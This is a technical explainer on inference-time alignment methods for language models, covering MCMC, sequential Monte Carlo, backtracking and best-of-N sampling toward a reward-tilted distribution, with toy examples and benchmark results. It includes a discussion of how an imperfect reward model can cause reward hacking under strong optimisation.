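Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) keeps one current response and repeatedly considers replacing it. QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, works as follows:

1. Draw a first response from the model.
2. Pick a random position in the current response, keep the text before it and let the model rewrite the rest.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × m_old/m_new), where m is the number of tokens. Otherwise, keep the old version.
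4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The acceptance rule comes from the ratio of the two responses' posterior probabilities. Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both. The reference probabilities also cancel because the reference model generated the new text. QAlign therefore needs only a reward model and a language model that can continue a given text.

If we treat the four responses as single tokens, each rewrite is a fresh draw from the reference policy. Suppose β = 1 and the chain starts at B. If the model proposes A, the chain moves to A with probability e^(−1), or 0.37. If it proposes C, the chain always moves, because C has a higher reward. From C, the chain accepts A with probability 0.22. Here is the distribution of the current response after several steps when the starting response is instead drawn from the reference policy.

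| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.374 | 0.258 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.235 | 0.367 | 0.274 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.347 | 0.286 | 0.154 |
| Posterior | 0.212 | 0.346 | 0.285 | 0.157 |

The chain takes longer to converge at low temperatures. At β = 0.1, D has a posterior probability of 98%, but the chain has only a 43% chance of being at D after ten steps, because it can't accept D until the model proposes it.

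Faria and Smith tested QAlign on a version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, that had not had preference training. They drew 1,024 solutions per question and chose the final answer by majority vote, or by similarity to the other samples when the task was open-ended. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.1% for QAlign, 62.3% for an ordinary majority vote and 53.5% for best-of-N, which returns the response with the highest score. The DPO-trained version of the model reached 65.6% with a majority vote. It narrowly beat QAlign on three of the five benchmarks, but the comparison leaves out the computation used for its DPO training. As computation increased, QAlign's error kept falling, while best-of-N's fell and then rose.

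A majority vote that weights independent samples by exp(r/β) scored 59.2%. With unlimited samples it would give the same answers as QAlign, since both approximate the same posterior. The eight-point gap between them therefore comes from the sampling, not the reward.

Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain would accept about half of its proposals. This means they chose the target distribution partly to suit the sampler, whereas in theory the target is fixed first.

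### Pruning unfinished responses

Rejection sampling and QAlign score only complete responses. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares partial ones, so it can abandon a bad response early. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a version called twisted SMC:

1. Start K responses in parallel.
2. Add a token to each.
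3. Weight each partial response by the ratio of its estimated value after the new token to its value before. (If the tokens come from a model other than the reference policy, the weight also corrects for that.)
4. Draw K partial responses from this set in proportion to their weights, with replacement. Promising ones may appear several times and others disappear.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, use the actual exp(r/β) in the last weights, and draw one response in proportion to them.

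Z(x) cancels because step 4 uses only relative weights. The ideal value of a partial response is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference policy might complete it. Suppose A and B begin with one word, and C and D with another. The ideal values are 0.223 for the first word and 0.705 for the second. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and normalising gives 0.558 and 0.442, which are the posterior probabilities of {A, B} and {C, D}. With ideal values, we could sample the posterior one word at a time without pruning.

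Computing the ideal values requires averaging over every possible completion, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate them. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) learns values without a reward model. Its network predicts how often a completion of the partial text would be preferred to the one the model produces by always choosing the most likely token. Converting those win rates into values still relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

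Agentic Monte Carlo applies SMC to models available only through an API, sampling from the posterior over an agent's actions and their results. Hwang and colleagues run 15 attempts at a task in parallel and prune them at selected steps, using a small open model trained to predict future reward. This model predicts the average reward rather than the log-average of exp(r/β), so the pruning gives no extra credit for the chance of a lucky outcome. Luck still affects the final choice, however, because they return the attempt with the highest reward.

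| Task, with GPT-5.1 as the agent | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the gain comes from making 15 attempts. Pruning hurt performance on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.1 already being so good at the task that the value model had little variety to learn from and discarded promising attempts. Pruning helped weaker agents more. With pruning, Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.543 on TextCraft, compared with 0.296 for best of 15.

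### Compounding errors and backtracking

No algorithm can sample efficiently from every tilted distribution. If one string of H coin flips has a high reward and all others have none, a sampler that can only query the reward has to search about 2^H strings. A sampler with the ideal values could go straight to that string, but computing those values is just as hard.

Learned values help, but small errors in them can add up. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the model generates strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string succeeds if it contains no c. The correct posterior uses a and b equally often. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. A sampler that works letter by letter then picks a 52.4% of the time. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of strings.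 Between the sampler's distribution and the correct posterior, it is 0.02 for one letter, 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues limit this damage by letting the sampler delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989:

1. Start with an empty response.
2. With probability ½, do nothing in this step.
3. Otherwise, choose at random between deleting the last token and adding a new one. Deletion has a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text. Each possible new token has a weight equal to its reference probability times the estimated value of the text that would result.
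4. After a set number of steps, return the response if it is complete. If not, start again.

In the long run, the walk moves from a text to its one-token extension as often as it moves back, at a rate that depends on the longer text's reference probability and estimated value. A complete response connects to only one other text, so if its estimated value is the true exp(r/β), the walk spends time there in proportion to π_ref exp(r/β), as the target distribution requires. Errors in the values of unfinished texts slow the walk but don't change this proportion.

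The guarantee assumes that the true reward is available for complete responses and that every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal one. For a response of length H, the number of steps then grows with H² and (1 + ε)⁴. Most runs may end with an incomplete response, so the total work grows with H³, although a modification reduces this to H². H² is 250,000 for a 500-token response, but treating blocks of tokens as single steps makes H smaller.

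A weaker guarantee requires only that the errors be small on average over texts from the posterior. However, developers usually train value networks on texts from the reference policy, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can succeed given only a small average relative error over those texts.

In experiments, backtracking brought the distribution of letter strings closer to the posterior, and its advantage grew with string length. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths by about a quarter but did not reduce the error in the distribution of their types. These gains generally required extra computation. The guarantee does not cover the tested version, which stops at the first complete response.

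### Best-of-N as approximate tilting

Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. On the four responses, best-of-3 has the same average reward, −0.81, as exact tilting at β = 0.8.

| | A | B | C | D | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 | 0.125 | 0.387 | 0.345 | 0.143 | 0.363 |
| Exact tilting, β = 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.334 | 0.312 | 0.194 | 0.346 |

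The two distributions are close, but best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. If D's reward rose from 0 to 100, best-of-3 would still return D 14% of the time, while tilting would almost always return it.

With continuous rewards, best-of-N multiplies a response's reference probability by N q^(N−1), where q is its reward quantile. Tilting multiplies the same probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the reward. The two factors match if r equals β(N − 1) log q plus a constant, which requires rewards that have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for single-step outputs the two methods agree exactly only in this case.

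The methods also provably converge for long outputs if each token depends on a limited context and the reward is a sum of local rewards. But only the divergence per token goes to zero, and the number of samples, N, has to grow exponentially with length. Allowing a KL divergence of 0.1 per token over 1,000 tokens would require e^100 samples.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get much closer to the reward-tilted distribution by drawing N at random from a Poisson distribution and adding one. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of this "best-of-Poisson" is at most 0.007 higher than that of exact tilting with the same average reward. They argue that assuming evenly spread rewards loses little generality, because any rewards can be converted to quantiles. This holds for best-of-N, but the conversion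 changes the tilted distribution, as it did in quantile reward policy optimisation.

Running QAlign for more steps brings its samples closer to a fixed target distribution, whereas increasing N in best-of-N changes the target. For normally distributed rewards, Faria and Smith derive the approximate temperature that best-of-N corresponds to. With a standard deviation of 1, this temperature falls from about 0.73 at N = 10 to 0.32 at N = 1,000.

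Best-of-N beats the reference policy with probability N/(N + 1) when judged by the reward model's own scores. But *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that its shortfall in true reward can grow with √N, because it also tends to select responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, discuss earlier work that found best-of-N suboptimal for average true reward, except when rewards are pass-or-fail. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for the true win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. A larger N finds better responses but also gives more weight to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, so N must not be too large.

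Their remedy is to return a random response from the top 1/M of the samples. With M fixed, drawing more samples does no harm. This is also Bayesian conditioning on the event that a response's score is in the top 1/M. For the four responses with M = 5, it gives C a probability of 0.75 and D a probability of 0.25, the same as the pass-or-fail rule.

Finding a good response and recognising it are separate problems. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) show in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that if a fraction γ of responses are good, (1/γ) log(1/ε) draws include at least one good response with probability at least 1 − ε. If 20% of responses are good, for example, about 23 draws give a 99% chance of including one. The rest of their theory concerns whether it is possible to learn from preference data which draws are good.

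### When exact samples are bad

The tilted distribution depends only on the reference policy, the reward and the likelihood, including β. If exact samples from it are bad, one of these is the cause, and a better optimiser or sampler cannot improve them. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, illustrates this with two samples equally likely under the reference policy. If the reward model scores the worse one higher, the exact optimum produces it more often.

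We can add a fifth response, E, to the example to see how much damage one error in the reward model can do. The reference policy produces E with probability 0.001. E's true reward is −5, but the reward model assigns it a reward of 1.

| Method | Share of E | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | −1.38 |
| Exact tilting, β = 1 | 0.8% | −0.95 |
| Exact tilting, β = 0.5 | 4.6% | −0.76 |
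| Exact tilting, β = 0.2 | 70% | −3.53 |
| Exact tilting, β = 0.1 | 99.8% | −4.99 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | −0.40 |

Best-of-10 does better here than exact tilting at any of these temperatures, because it can make E at most ten times as likely. Best-of-1,000 would return E 63% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues show the same pattern when they tilt exactly by an imperfect reward, with the true reward rising at first and then collapsing. They also prove that, for both exact tilting and best-of-N, a true reward that is bounded and depends only on the reward model's score can change direction at most once as the optimisation gets stronger. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point, but it needs examples with both the reward model's score and the true reward.

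Bad text can be blamed on the target only if the samples come from it, and Zhao and colleagues provide a way to check this. Since β log Z is the highest penalised reward any policy can reach, we can use an estimate of log Z to estimate a policy's remaining KL divergence from the posterior. On average, an ordinary SMC run gives a lower bound on log Z, and a run that includes one exact posterior sample gives an upper bound. If the bounds are close and the divergence is near zero, but the text is still bad, more training towards the same target will not improve it.
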